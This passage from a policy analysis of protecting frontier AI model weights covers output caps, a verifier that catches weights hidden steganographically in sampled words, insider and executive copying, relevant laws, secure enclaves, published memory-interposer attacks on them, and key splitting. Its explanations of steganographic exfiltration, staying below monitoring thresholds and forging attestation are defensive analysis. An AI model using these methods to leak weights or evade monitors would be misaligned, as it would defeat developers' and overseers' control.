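
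Anthropic's other reason is that developers are making distillation harder, which gives rivals more incentive to steal a model's weights instead. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains similar abilities.

### Why a large file takes time to steal

A cap on outgoing data works if it slows the transfer of a stolen model enough for someone to notice, even if the cap itself can't detect theft. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, and the time it takes to send depends on how fast the network lets data out.

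| Rate at which data can leave | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

The first rate is ordinary inside a data center, and the second is what a decent home connection provides. By contrast, someone could steal a customer list or a page of training notes in a second or two even at the slowest rate in the table, so a cap does little to protect secrets like these.

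Developers can set a very low cap on outgoing data from a backup store or a research cluster, since neither has much reason to send data out. The servers that answer customers are harder to limit because they have to send out text all day, often hundreds of gigabytes of it, and a cap below that level would cut off paying customers. These servers also hold the full weights in memory, so a thief who has taken one over can stay under the cap by sending the weights out as part of the answers.

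### Checking the answers for hidden weights

Rinberg and colleagues tried to block this route. If a compromised server printed the weights as numbers, a filter that looks for long strings of digits would catch them. A better filter would use a language model to flag text that reads strangely. Neither would catch steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

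A language model's answers have plenty of room for hidden data because the model picks each word partly at random. Suppose it gives the next word a 60 percent chance of being "river", 30 percent of being "stream" and 10 percent of being "creek". The server commonly draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "river" if the number is below 0.6, "stream" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "creek" if it is higher. A compromised server can ignore the draw and choose whichever word encodes the next piece of the stolen file. With these odds, each choice can carry about 1.3 bits on average while the three words still appear as often as they should and the customer still gets a sensible answer.

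The defense relies on how computers produce random numbers. A formula generates them from a starting number, called a seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate the same numbers again. Rinberg and colleagues propose a second, trusted server, the verifier, which has the seed and the same model. It reruns the model on the customer's request and the answer, and works out which word each random number should have produced. If the number was 0.72, for example, the word should have been "stream", and finding "river" instead would be suspicious. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can process it in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating it word by word.

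Honest servers do not always match either, because chips round their sums slightly differently from one run to the next. The boundary between "river" and "stream" might fall at 0.6001 on one server and 0.5999 on another, so if the draw was 0.6000, an honest server could have produced either word. The verifier estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each word and flags words that are too unlikely. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the near-ties, which are uncommon.

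Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four models with published weights, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they put the information that a thief could get out undetected at less than 0.5 percent, a slowdown of at least 200 times. They apply this to a one-terabyte model on a channel that carries 1,000 gigabytes a day. Without the verifier the theft takes about a day. With it, no more than 5 gigabytes a day can leak, and the theft takes more than 200 days. (The paper prints the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure only works in gigabytes.)

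That comparison slightly overstates how much the defense helps. To steal a terabyte in one day over this channel, a thief would have to fill it entirely with weights, and every customer would receive gibberish. A thief who kept sending customers usable responses would need more than a day even without a verifier. The largest model tested also has only about 30 billion weights, and the limit for a leading commercial model could be higher or lower.

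The paper gives two false alarm rates that differ by a factor of 100. Its abstract puts the rate below 10^-2, or one in a hundred, while its list of contributions gives 10^-2 percent, or one in ten thousand. Per million honest items checked, the first would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team could investigate a hundred alarms, but it would soon start ignoring ten thousand. Which figure is correct probably determines whether anyone could rely on the verifier as an alarm at a large provider, so the discrepancy matters even if it is only a typing error.

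The scheme also needs a verifier that the thief has not taken over. The verifier has to run the model, so it needs its own full copy of the weights, which the developer must also guard.

### What a slower theft is worth

Suppose the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing a theft on each day it is under way. A thief who needs d days then succeeds with probability 0.99^d, which is 99 percent for a one-day theft and about 13 percent for a 200-day theft. The developer's daily chance of noticing is the same in both cases, but the longer theft gives it 200 chances instead of one.

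If a theft takes a long time, the model is also older by the time the thief has all of it. Davidson and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, matching the stolen model would take roughly 45 percent less computing at the end of those 200 days than at the start.

An incident at Anthropic suggests how long an intrusion can last. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and that nobody had accessed any weights. The contractors could use the model but could not reach the file containing its weights, so this intrusion was much easier than stealing weights would be. Still,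 a thief who had two weeks could complete a one-day theft of the weights with time to spare, while a thief who needed 200 days would have only 7 percent of the file, which does not work until it is nearly complete.

The calculation assumes that each day carries an independent chance of detection, which overstates the developer's chance of catching the thief. If the thief has found a method that the monitors cannot detect at all, the risk is no higher on day 200 than on day one. If there is a 50 percent chance that the thief has such a method, and otherwise a 1 percent chance of detection each day, the 200-day theft succeeds about 57 percent of the time. An insider who knows how the monitors work is much more likely than a stranger to find such a method.

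Size is also a weaker barrier than it looked, because later research found that weights can be compressed far more than earlier estimates assumed. If a thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, copying it out would take 50 days instead of 200. With a 1 percent chance of being caught each day, the thief's chance of success would rise from 13 to about 60 percent.

### People the controls do not bind

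People with physical access to the machines can avoid many of the controls described so far. At a gigabyte a second, they could copy two terabytes onto a portable drive in about 33 minutes, and a cap on network traffic wouldn't stop them. Encrypting the stored file helps until a machine loads the weights to run them. After that, protection depends on whether the chip can hide its memory from the person operating it, which secure enclaves are designed to do.

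The buildings may not be much of an obstacle either. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a 2025 report that circulated in the White House warned that thieves could take models from today's leading AI data centers. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, fears that developers will end up with dozens of sites that they cannot rebuild to the necessary security standard. His concern is Chinese espionage, but technicians who work at a vulnerable site could take a model at least as easily as a foreign agent could.

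Administrative access is the authority to change how a computer system behaves, including each user's permissions. Every control on Anthropic's list has an administrator. Someone maintains the list of approved software, someone can raise the cap on outgoing data for a legitimate transfer between two data centers, and someone decides which alarms the monitoring service raises. A company can require two people for these changes as well, but someone also has to administer that requirement.

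The people who set the rules rank above the administrators and do not need to defeat any controls to copy a model. For example, a chief executive might want a private copy of the company's newest model to run on its own accelerators, outside the normal inventory. He tells the head of infrastructure that it is for a confidential project. An engineer files the request from an approved device, and a colleague approves it because the order came from the chief executive. The copy goes to a storage location inside the perimeter, so no data leaves the network. If the monitoring service raises an alarm, it goes to a security team that reports to him. He now has personal control of a second copy, even though all ten controls worked as designed.

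Checking the model's answers for hidden weights would not help in this case. The verifier compares what a server sends to customers with what the model should have produced, and the private copy has no customers. If the developer owns the verifier, the chief executive could also order someone to turn it off.

An approver who works for the person making the request is in much the same position as the base commanders whom the AEC made custodians of their own forces' bombs. A company could instead require the second approval to come from someone its managers cannot fire, perhaps at a regulator or an independent trustee. That person's role would resemble that of the separate detachments that controlled the arming plugs. Anthropic's list describes the second person only as an employee.

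The controls restrain even a chief executive somewhat, because he needs at least a few people to go along with him, and any of them could refuse, or tell the board or a journalist. This restraint weakens as AI agents take over running the company's systems, since an agent with the right permissions can both file a request and carry it out.

### Legal duties to secure weights

California and the European Union expect developers to protect weights from people inside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law does not set a level of security, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

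The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, gives more detail. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include "insider threats". The code's measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights.

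This is hard to reconcile with an exclusion for everyone who can request access. The mismatch does not prove that Anthropic is breaking either set of rules, because Anthropic says that its risk report was not written to cover every legal requirement and that separate documents cover the rest. The code is also open to interpretation on how capable an insider the security has to stop.

SB 53 constrains the people in charge in two ways. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish and justify the new version within 30 days, so executives cannot secretly weaken the written rules for long. The law also protects employees responsible for safety risks who report serious dangers, which might embolden an engineer whom the chief executive asks for a private copy of the weights. The fines, at most $1 million per violation, are small for the companies these duties cover, which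 have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The larger gap in SB 53 comes from the word "unauthorized", because the law leaves it mostly to the developer to decide who may authorize a transfer of weights. If the company's framework gives that power to its chief executive, a copy made on his orders is authorized, and the duty to guard against internal parties does not cover it.

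## Secure enclaves and attestation

A law that lets the chief executive authorize copies does little to restrain him, and a company rule that his own staff enforce does only slightly more. Hardware might restrain him more effectively if it could tie the weights to particular chips, making copies useless elsewhere. Secure enclaves are the main attempt at this. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator.

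Enclaves already involve a kind of divided custody. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a cloud provider such as Microsoft runs the chip, a chipmaker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. Chipmakers designed server enclaves mainly for customers who rent computers and don't want the provider to read their files. A custodian of weights would have the harder task of using enclaves to stop a developer from freely copying its own model.

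### From an encrypted file to a running model

Encrypting the stored file stops helping once a machine loads the weights, because an administrator can then copy them out of its memory. An enclave is supposed to close this gap, in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key-holder, which could be a company, a public body or a program that one of them runs.
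2. When a machine starts, a small security processor takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. Engineers call this measured start-up.
3. The chip lists the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a key that derives from a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture. Anyone can check the signature, but producing it takes the secret.
4. The key-holder checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match software on an approved list.
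5. If they do, the key-holder sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

The signed report is called an attestation. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system that works this way for whole clusters of machines and is meant to protect model weights, among other things. The design treats both the cloud provider and the administrators of the company running the model as untrusted. Decryption keys exist only in the enclave's memory, never in a settings file that an administrator could open.

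Some enclaves don't keep out the developer's own staff. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that Kubernetes, the software many companies use to manage clusters, lets an administrator open a command line inside a protected machine and read whatever is there. Their design releases keys only to the AI application, after measuring it separately, and disables memory-dumping tools.

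### NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA has built enclaves into its data center accelerators since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it publishes few details of how they work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the design from patents, public documents and the messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

The accelerator needs a central processor (CPU) with its own enclave, usually Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one. They encrypt its memory with a key that the real computer's operator never has.

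NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each accelerator at the factory, where nobody can change it afterward. As far as Gu and colleagues could tell, only one small security processor on the chip can read that key. When the accelerator starts, it runs only firmware (built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed. The chip then combines its secret key with fingerprints of the firmware to produce the key it uses to sign its reports.

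A program in the protected virtual machine next sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator includes that number in its signed report, so an operator can't pass off an old report as a new one. The report also has 64 records with fingerprints of the accelerator's components. The program checks a chain of five certificates ending at NVIDIA's root certificate, and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It compares the fingerprints with the correct ones, which it gets from another NVIDIA service. If every check passes, the user can let the accelerator start work.

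The weights then travel from the CPU to the accelerator in encrypted form, since somebody could tap the connection. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they sit in plaintext in the accelerator's own memory, where the chip protects them by controlling which programs can read them. The chip reads the weights constantly, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Gu and colleagues agree that the weights must be in plaintext at this point, so Asad and colleagues seem to be wrong in describing this memory as encrypted. The memory shares a sealed package with the processor, and Gu and colleagues think anyone who opened the package to probe it would run a high risk of destroying the chip.

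They also tested how well the accelerator blocks access from its host computer. With protection on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million control addresses still returned values when the host read them, and no public document explains what those addresses do. They may well be harmless, but a custodian could not find out without NVIDIA's help.

### What the protection costs

If enclaves halved a developer's computing capacity, no company would use them willingly and few legislatures would require them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance loss on a server with eight B200s, accelerators from the generation after Hopper. They ran the same work with the protection on and off.

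| Work | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, one accelerator, well configured | under 1% |
| Answering requests, four accelerators, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight accelerators, well configured | about 3% |
| Answering requests, poorly configured | 30 to 40% |
| Training, eight accelerators | 10 to 13% |

With protection on, the arithmetic inside the accelerator is hardly any slower, and the delays come from communication. Every command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. In one test, software that sent about 181 separate commands for each step of generating text took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the software bundled the commands together, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Accelerators also encrypt the data they send one another, which accounts for the whole slowdown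 in training.

Loading the weights is also much slower. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured in one test, filling a B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory would take about 52 seconds instead of 4, though loading happens only when the model starts. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

Schambach and colleagues got far worse results on an H200, a late Hopper chip. Protection cut the output of a small Llama model by 35 to 63 percent, with the biggest losses when the machine handled few requests at once. This looks like the configuration problem that Asad and Grunseid describe, but the two studies used different chips, models and software, so it is hard to be sure. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that develops confidential computing systems and has an interest in showing small losses, but they published their unfavorable results too.

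For a developer answering requests with 10,000 accelerators, a 3 percent loss is equivalent to giving up 300 of them, which is annoying but tolerable. The slowdown is harder to justify in training, where a 90-day run would take another 10 to 13 days at the measured rates, and a company racing its competitors would resent that. Large runs also spread across many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the real delay could be longer.

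### A lock on every copy

Encryption can prevent unauthorized use of model weights, much as a permissive action link does for a warhead. Every copy of an encrypted file is also encrypted, so a thief without the key could not run the model, no matter how many copies they took.

The secret inside the chip makes possession exclusive again, so only one party can have the chip at a time, as with an arming plug. The manufacturer intends the secret to be impossible to read out, so nobody should be able to make a second chip that passes for the first.

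This would fix the law imagined earlier, which required a government agency's consent to run a model but failed because the developer kept a working copy. If every copy is encrypted and the agency holds the key, the developer can't start the model without the agency's consent, however many copies it keeps. If the developer owns the only approved machines, the agency can't run the model alone either. Asad and colleagues note that enclaves don't keep a service available, so whoever controls the machines can always switch them off.

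Still, a model's key has to be released far more often than the code for a bomb, which an officer might never need in his whole career. A developer's machines restart all the time, and each one needs the key again when it does. No human could consider every request, so a program would have to release the key automatically to any machine with a valid attestation report. The custodian would exercise judgment in choosing which software to approve and in deciding whether to stop releasing keys altogether.

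If a custodian stopped releasing the decryption key, machines that had already loaded the weights would be unaffected. To halt them, the custodian would need the approved software to request permission again every few hours and shut down without it. Unlike a code released by mistake, which unlocks one bomb, a decryption key that leaks from the enclave unlocks every copy of that file, including any stolen years earlier.

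### What a valid report leaves out

Attestation can show that an approved copy of the weights is present on a given machine, but not that there are no copies elsewhere. Suppose an inspector collects valid reports from all 1,000 machines on a developer's list. She has good evidence that those machines are running approved software. But the developer could have another machine running a plaintext copy, which doesn't need a decryption key and so never has to produce a report.

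More detailed attestation reports have the same limitation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended attestation to cover the model and data used in an operation such as fine-tuning or a chat. Common operations took less than 11 percent longer. A regulator could use such reports to confirm that the model answering the public is the one that passed its safety tests, but would learn nothing about a different model that the developer runs privately.

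An attestation report may not establish which machine sent it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a client check a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A key-holder that relied on such a protocol could check one machine and send the decryption key to another.

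A bigger problem is that if a developer encrypts the weights only at the end of training, months of plaintext checkpoints already exist. One from the last week would be nearly as good as the finished model, and anyone who kept it could run it outside the enclave. To prevent this, the enclave has to cover training from the beginning, with the higher overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured.

Even that depends on the training software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, stresses that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved program contains a line that saves an unencrypted checkpoint to an outside disk, the machine will produce a valid report while it leaks the model. An independent reviewer would have to read the code before approving it. But researchers change their training code constantly, and every change alters the fingerprint,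 so the reviewer would either delay the work or start approving changes without reading them. Researchers who study a model's internals also want direct access to its weights, which a strict enclave would deny them.

A custodian could more easily apply these rules to a finished model, because its software changes less often, but by then someone may already have made a plaintext copy of the weights.

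### The people behind the keys

Enclaves reduce the number of people who can read the weights, but somebody still has to run the system. The primer on SEV-SNP says AMD's customers have to trust AMD to have put no backdoor in the chip, to keep its root keys safe, to write security firmware without exploitable flaws and to issue authentic certificates. A person with a manufacturer's root signing key could certify a fake chip, and whoever holds the decryption key for the weights could not tell it from a real one.

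Whether this matters depends on whom the custodian suspects. A chipmaker is fairly independent of AI developers, although the largest developers are also its best customers. It is much less independent of the government of the country where it is based, which may be able to order it to sign something.

Manufacturers also control updates. In June 2026, *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an AMD firmware update had silently disabled memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors, while the more expensive Pro versions kept it. Days later, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reported that AMD had promised to restore the feature in July. These were desktop chips with simpler protection, and nothing suggests that AMD meant any harm. But the episode shows that a company that signs updates can easily remove a protection from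 machines it has already sold. On a server, attestation would reveal that the firmware had changed, but the key-holder would probably still have to ask the manufacturer whether the new version was safe.

A manufacturer can also abandon a technology. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel plans to drop SGX, its older enclave design, after its next line of server processors and concentrate on TDX. Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s. A custody arrangement meant to last for decades would have to move to new hardware several times, and each move would give someone an opportunity to decrypt the weights.

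The decryption key is the most sensitive item. If the developer keeps it, the chief executive can order staff to use it, and the hardware protects the company only from outsiders. Giving the whole key to one outside custodian transfers that power to the custodian, so people propose splitting the key among several parties.

There are also ways around the keyholders. Researchers keep finding flaws that let software on the host machine defeat an enclave, with no need to touch the hardware:

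- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. This is precisely the secret that is supposed to be impossible to export.
- *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that interferes with how AMD's chips set up their memory protections. Afterwards a malicious host can read and alter a protected machine's memory, or forge valid reports.
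- *SKYFALL*, from November 2026, shows how privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

A timeline of enclave failures on the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying encrypted data. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and a careful key-holder can refuse machines that haven't installed it. But a developer could extract a copy of the weights between the discovery of a flaw and the update, and no later fix would undo that.

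### Attacks on the memory

Updates help much less against someone who can open the server. In 2025 and 2026 researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the best known of four attacks on secure enclaves. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. WireTap and Battering RAM came out shortly before it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the details of WireTap, and SecurityWeek covered Battering RAM. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published the fourth attack in *DDRop* in September 2026.

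| Attack | Enclaves affected | Server memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and forged reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | about $50 | Extracted secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key and forged reports |
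| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read a protected machine's memory and forged a report (on TDX) |

The last two attacks matter most because current servers use DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues ran theirs on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's notice also covers fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), TEE.fail and Battering RAM both stem from deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who watches the memory traffic can learn to recognize the patterns without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers varied the result with every write, but could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this variation to protect as much as a terabyte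 on servers, and cannot restore it on existing chips with an update.

DDRop instead exploits the processor's inability to check whether encrypted data in memory is current. If the interposer discards an update, the processor keeps using the old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a protected machine into debugging mode, copy its memory in plaintext and put everything back, leaving no sign of tampering in its attestation. They also started their own machine and made it pass as one running approved software. Intel has a stricter mode that would prevent the first attack but not the second.

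The forged report is the more worrying result for custody of weights. A key-holder who accepts it sends the decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it, and one such mistake is enough to produce a plaintext copy. Chuang and colleagues showed that a forged report also undermines NVIDIA's protection. Without breaking into an accelerator, they forged the report from the Intel processor beside it, presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran the work with no protection.

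An attack on one machine can undermine attestation for others. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, points out that each Intel SGX processor has its own key, so stealing one compromises only that processor's identity. But a verifier cannot detect that a report was signed with a stolen key. If it accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can extract the key from one second-hand processor at home and use it to forge reports for machines anywhere. The manufacturer could revoke the key, but only if it learned of the theft.

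### When the suspect owns the data center

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for these attacks, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also describes them as out of scope.

This position is reasonable for the customers the chipmakers had in mind. A bank that rents machines from a big cloud company worries about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a nosy administrator. It can usually assume that the company won't send someone to fit a circuit board inside its own servers, since the company would lose a great deal of business if customers found out. Asad and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They trust the cloud company as the owner of the building but not as the operator of the software.

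Chipmakers rely on a machine's operator to keep it physically secure. That assumption fails when a custodian wants to restrain the party that owns the building. A developer with its own data center decides who enters, who services the machines and which cameras work. It can buy identical servers to practice on, and it needs to tamper with only one of the thousands in use. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects, many of which use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator.

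De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get the brief access that DDRop requires: a rogue technician or contractor, tampering with parts before they reach the data center, and legal compulsion by the authorities. Legal compulsion would be especially relevant if the custodian were trying to check a government.

The coded locks on bombs had the same weakness, since they could not fully protect a seized weapon. A developer that owns its machines is in the same position as someone who has seized a weapon, and it has unlimited time to try to break the lock.

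Enclaves would still make an insider's job harder. A chief executive can now get a private copy by giving an engineer an ordinary-looking order. If the weights were kept in enclaves and an outsider held the keys, he would need people willing to knowingly open a server and attack it. That is difficult to pass off as a confidential project, and people who know they are doing wrong are more likely to refuse or to talk. But the technical skill required is becoming less of an obstacle. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers are releasing their board designs, firmware and attack code.

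### Approved machines, sealed boxes and other people's buildings

Defenders of enclaves point out that all four attacks require someone to install a device in a particular machine. *TEE Anchor* therefore argues that machines in tightly guarded data centers are safer, and proposes that an organization vouch for the ones it operates. This would address attacks run on a second-hand processor in somebody's home, but it does little if the organization itself is under suspicion.

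A stricter version would work better for custody. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users approve individual processors they know to be in secure places and send secrets only to those. A public custodian could record the identity of each processor when the developer installs it, and release the key only to the recorded processors. A key stolen from any other processor would then be useless, and the developer would have to attack a machine on the list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related problem of assuring users which data center their protected machine runs in. Several blockchain projects have begun to adopt both kinds of check.

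Better chips would help too. According to the primer on SEV-SNP, AMD has begun to narrow the range of physical attacks it excludes from its threat model. But Chuang and colleagues say that encryption that varies with every write and covers a terabyte of memory still needs research. A developer that has just bought thousands of servers also will not want to replace them all.

Another option is to make the machine resist tampering. Banks already keep important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that can erase their contents when someone tries to open them. This is close to the self-destroying weapon that Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought full protection would require. A mistaken trigger is also much easier to recover from with weights than with warheads, because if a sealed server wipes its keys by mistake, the custodian can check the machine and load the encrypted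 file again.

An AI server is larger and harder to seal than a hardware security module, which can be as small as a card. The server draws many kilowatts, needs heavy cooling and contains parts that regularly fail, so technicians have to open it. After every repair, someone from outside the company would have to inspect the machine and seal it again. With thousands of servers, this would be a full-time job for a resident team. A developer might reduce the work by sealing only the machines that run its most capable model, but then it could not run that model on the rest of its fleet.

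The custodian could instead put the machines in a building that the developer doesn't control. The developer would run its software there remotely, an independent company would guard the hardware, and a third party would hold the decryption key. This arrangement most resembles the Nike Hercules sites, where a separate detachment was in charge of the arming plug. The developer would need help from someone at the site to get a plaintext copy by tampering with a server.

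Renting from a cloud company is a step in this direction, and Anthropic already rents from Amazon and Google. But both have invested in Anthropic, and Google develops competing models, so neither is a disinterested guard. The developer would also have to train the model at the independent site, since otherwise it could keep an unencrypted checkpoint elsewhere. A site in the same country offers little protection against a government that can order the guards to let it in. Guards abroad would be harder to coerce, but few governments would let foreign guards protect their most capable model.

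## Dividing the weights or their key among several parties

Even if the machines are in an independent building, someone still holds the whole decryption key unless the parties split it among themselves. The method for splitting a key is old, simple and sound, but it protects the key only until someone wants to use the model.

### Two shares out of three

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. Doing this with padlocks would take 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir instead proposes a threshold split, which divides a secret into n shares so that any k shares are enough to rebuild it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

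Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, and 13 becomes 2. Whoever divides the secret picks a random slope from 0 to 10, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. Each party gets the line's value at a different point.

| Party | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
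| Developer | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Government body | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Independent trustee | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The secret is the value at x = 0, and any two points are enough to find it. From the developer's point to the government's, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, so the slope is 3 modulo 11, and one step back from 10 gives 7. The government and the trustee get a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from 2 give −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Between the developer's point and the trustee's, the value changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also find a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

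A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The developer knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Every secret from 0 to 10 fits that point with some slope; a secret of 4, for example, fits with a slope of 6. A faster computer would not help, because all eleven answers are equally likely.

To require k shares, the divider uses a random curve of degree k − 1, since two points fix a line, three fix a parabola, and so on. A real key needs a much larger prime than 11. Each share is about as long as the secret, so splitting a two-terabyte weight file this way would require every party to store two terabytes. It is easier to encrypt the file and split the key, which is typically 32 bytes.

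A developer might agree to shared control voluntarily. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) suggests that partners who pool data, chips or talent may want a guarantee that they will all share in the profits. A company could also use shared control to prove that it obeys a law, since the outside party would know how and when the model runs.

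### How much a split reduces the risk

At the invented leak rate used earlier for full copies, each holder has a 9.6 percent chance of a leak over five years. If shares leak independently at that rate and nobody renews them, the chance that at least two of three leak is 3 × 0.096² × 0.904 + 0.096³, or about 2.6 percent, a tenth of the risk with three full copies. A thief would also need the encrypted file, so the actual risk should be somewhat lower.

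The split also affects the risk that nobody can use the model. The table assumes, as before, that each holder has a 10 percent chance of refusing over the five years.

| Arrangement | Chance that enough leaks to unlock the model | Chance that refusals block its use |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 9.6% | 10% |
| Three full copies | 26.1% | 0.1% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three shares, all needed | 0.09% | 27.1% |

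Requiring two of three parties is the only arrangement here that does better than a single holder on both counts. Shamir recommends this pattern, in which any k of n = 2k − 1 shares are enough to recover the key, and warns that giving every member a veto can paralyze a group.

The holders can reduce the risk further by renewing their shares, which means drawing a new line through the same secret. If the slope changes from 3 to 5, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the developer's old 10 and the government's new 6 would calculate the wrong secret, 3. If the holders renew their shares every year, two shares would have to leak in the same year, and the five-year risk would fall to about 0.6 percent. This depends on the holders destroying their old shares, because two old shares from the same set still rebuild the key.

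Collusion is a bigger worry than leaks if the custodians are meant to restrain the developer. In a two-of-three split, the developer already holds one share and needs only one accomplice. With five parties and a threshold of three, it would need two accomplices, and the leak risk would drop to about 0.8 percent.

Adding parties helps only if they are independent of one another. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". The same would be true of a key divided among a company, its largest investor and an auditor the company pays.

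### Consent to the first use

Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its checks by computer. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key. The signing device reads any three cards, makes a temporary copy of the key, signs the check and destroys the copy. He notes that the device stores no secrets, so the company need not protect it against inspection. The company still needs to protect it against tampering, because a device modified to save the temporary copy could sign checks from then on without any cards.

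A divided decryption key has the same weakness. Suppose that in January the developer asks to run its model for a week of vaccine research, and the government body agrees. The developer's machine combines the two shares to rebuild the key and decrypts the weights. An engineer, acting on orders, saves the key, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. In March the developer wants to use the model for something the government body opposes, and the body withholds its share. The developer can still decrypt the weights with the saved key, so the body lost its ability to block later uses when it approved the vaccine research.

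Renewing the shares in February would not have helped, because the new shares encode the same key. Encrypting the file again under a new key would not have helped either, since the developer could have kept the old file or the plaintext weights. A cap on outgoing data has no noticeable effect on the transfer of a 32-byte key.

The parties could combine the shares on a machine that the developer does not control, but then whoever controls that machine could keep the key. They could also rebuild the key inside an enclave, which is only as trustworthy as its hardware and the people with physical access to it.

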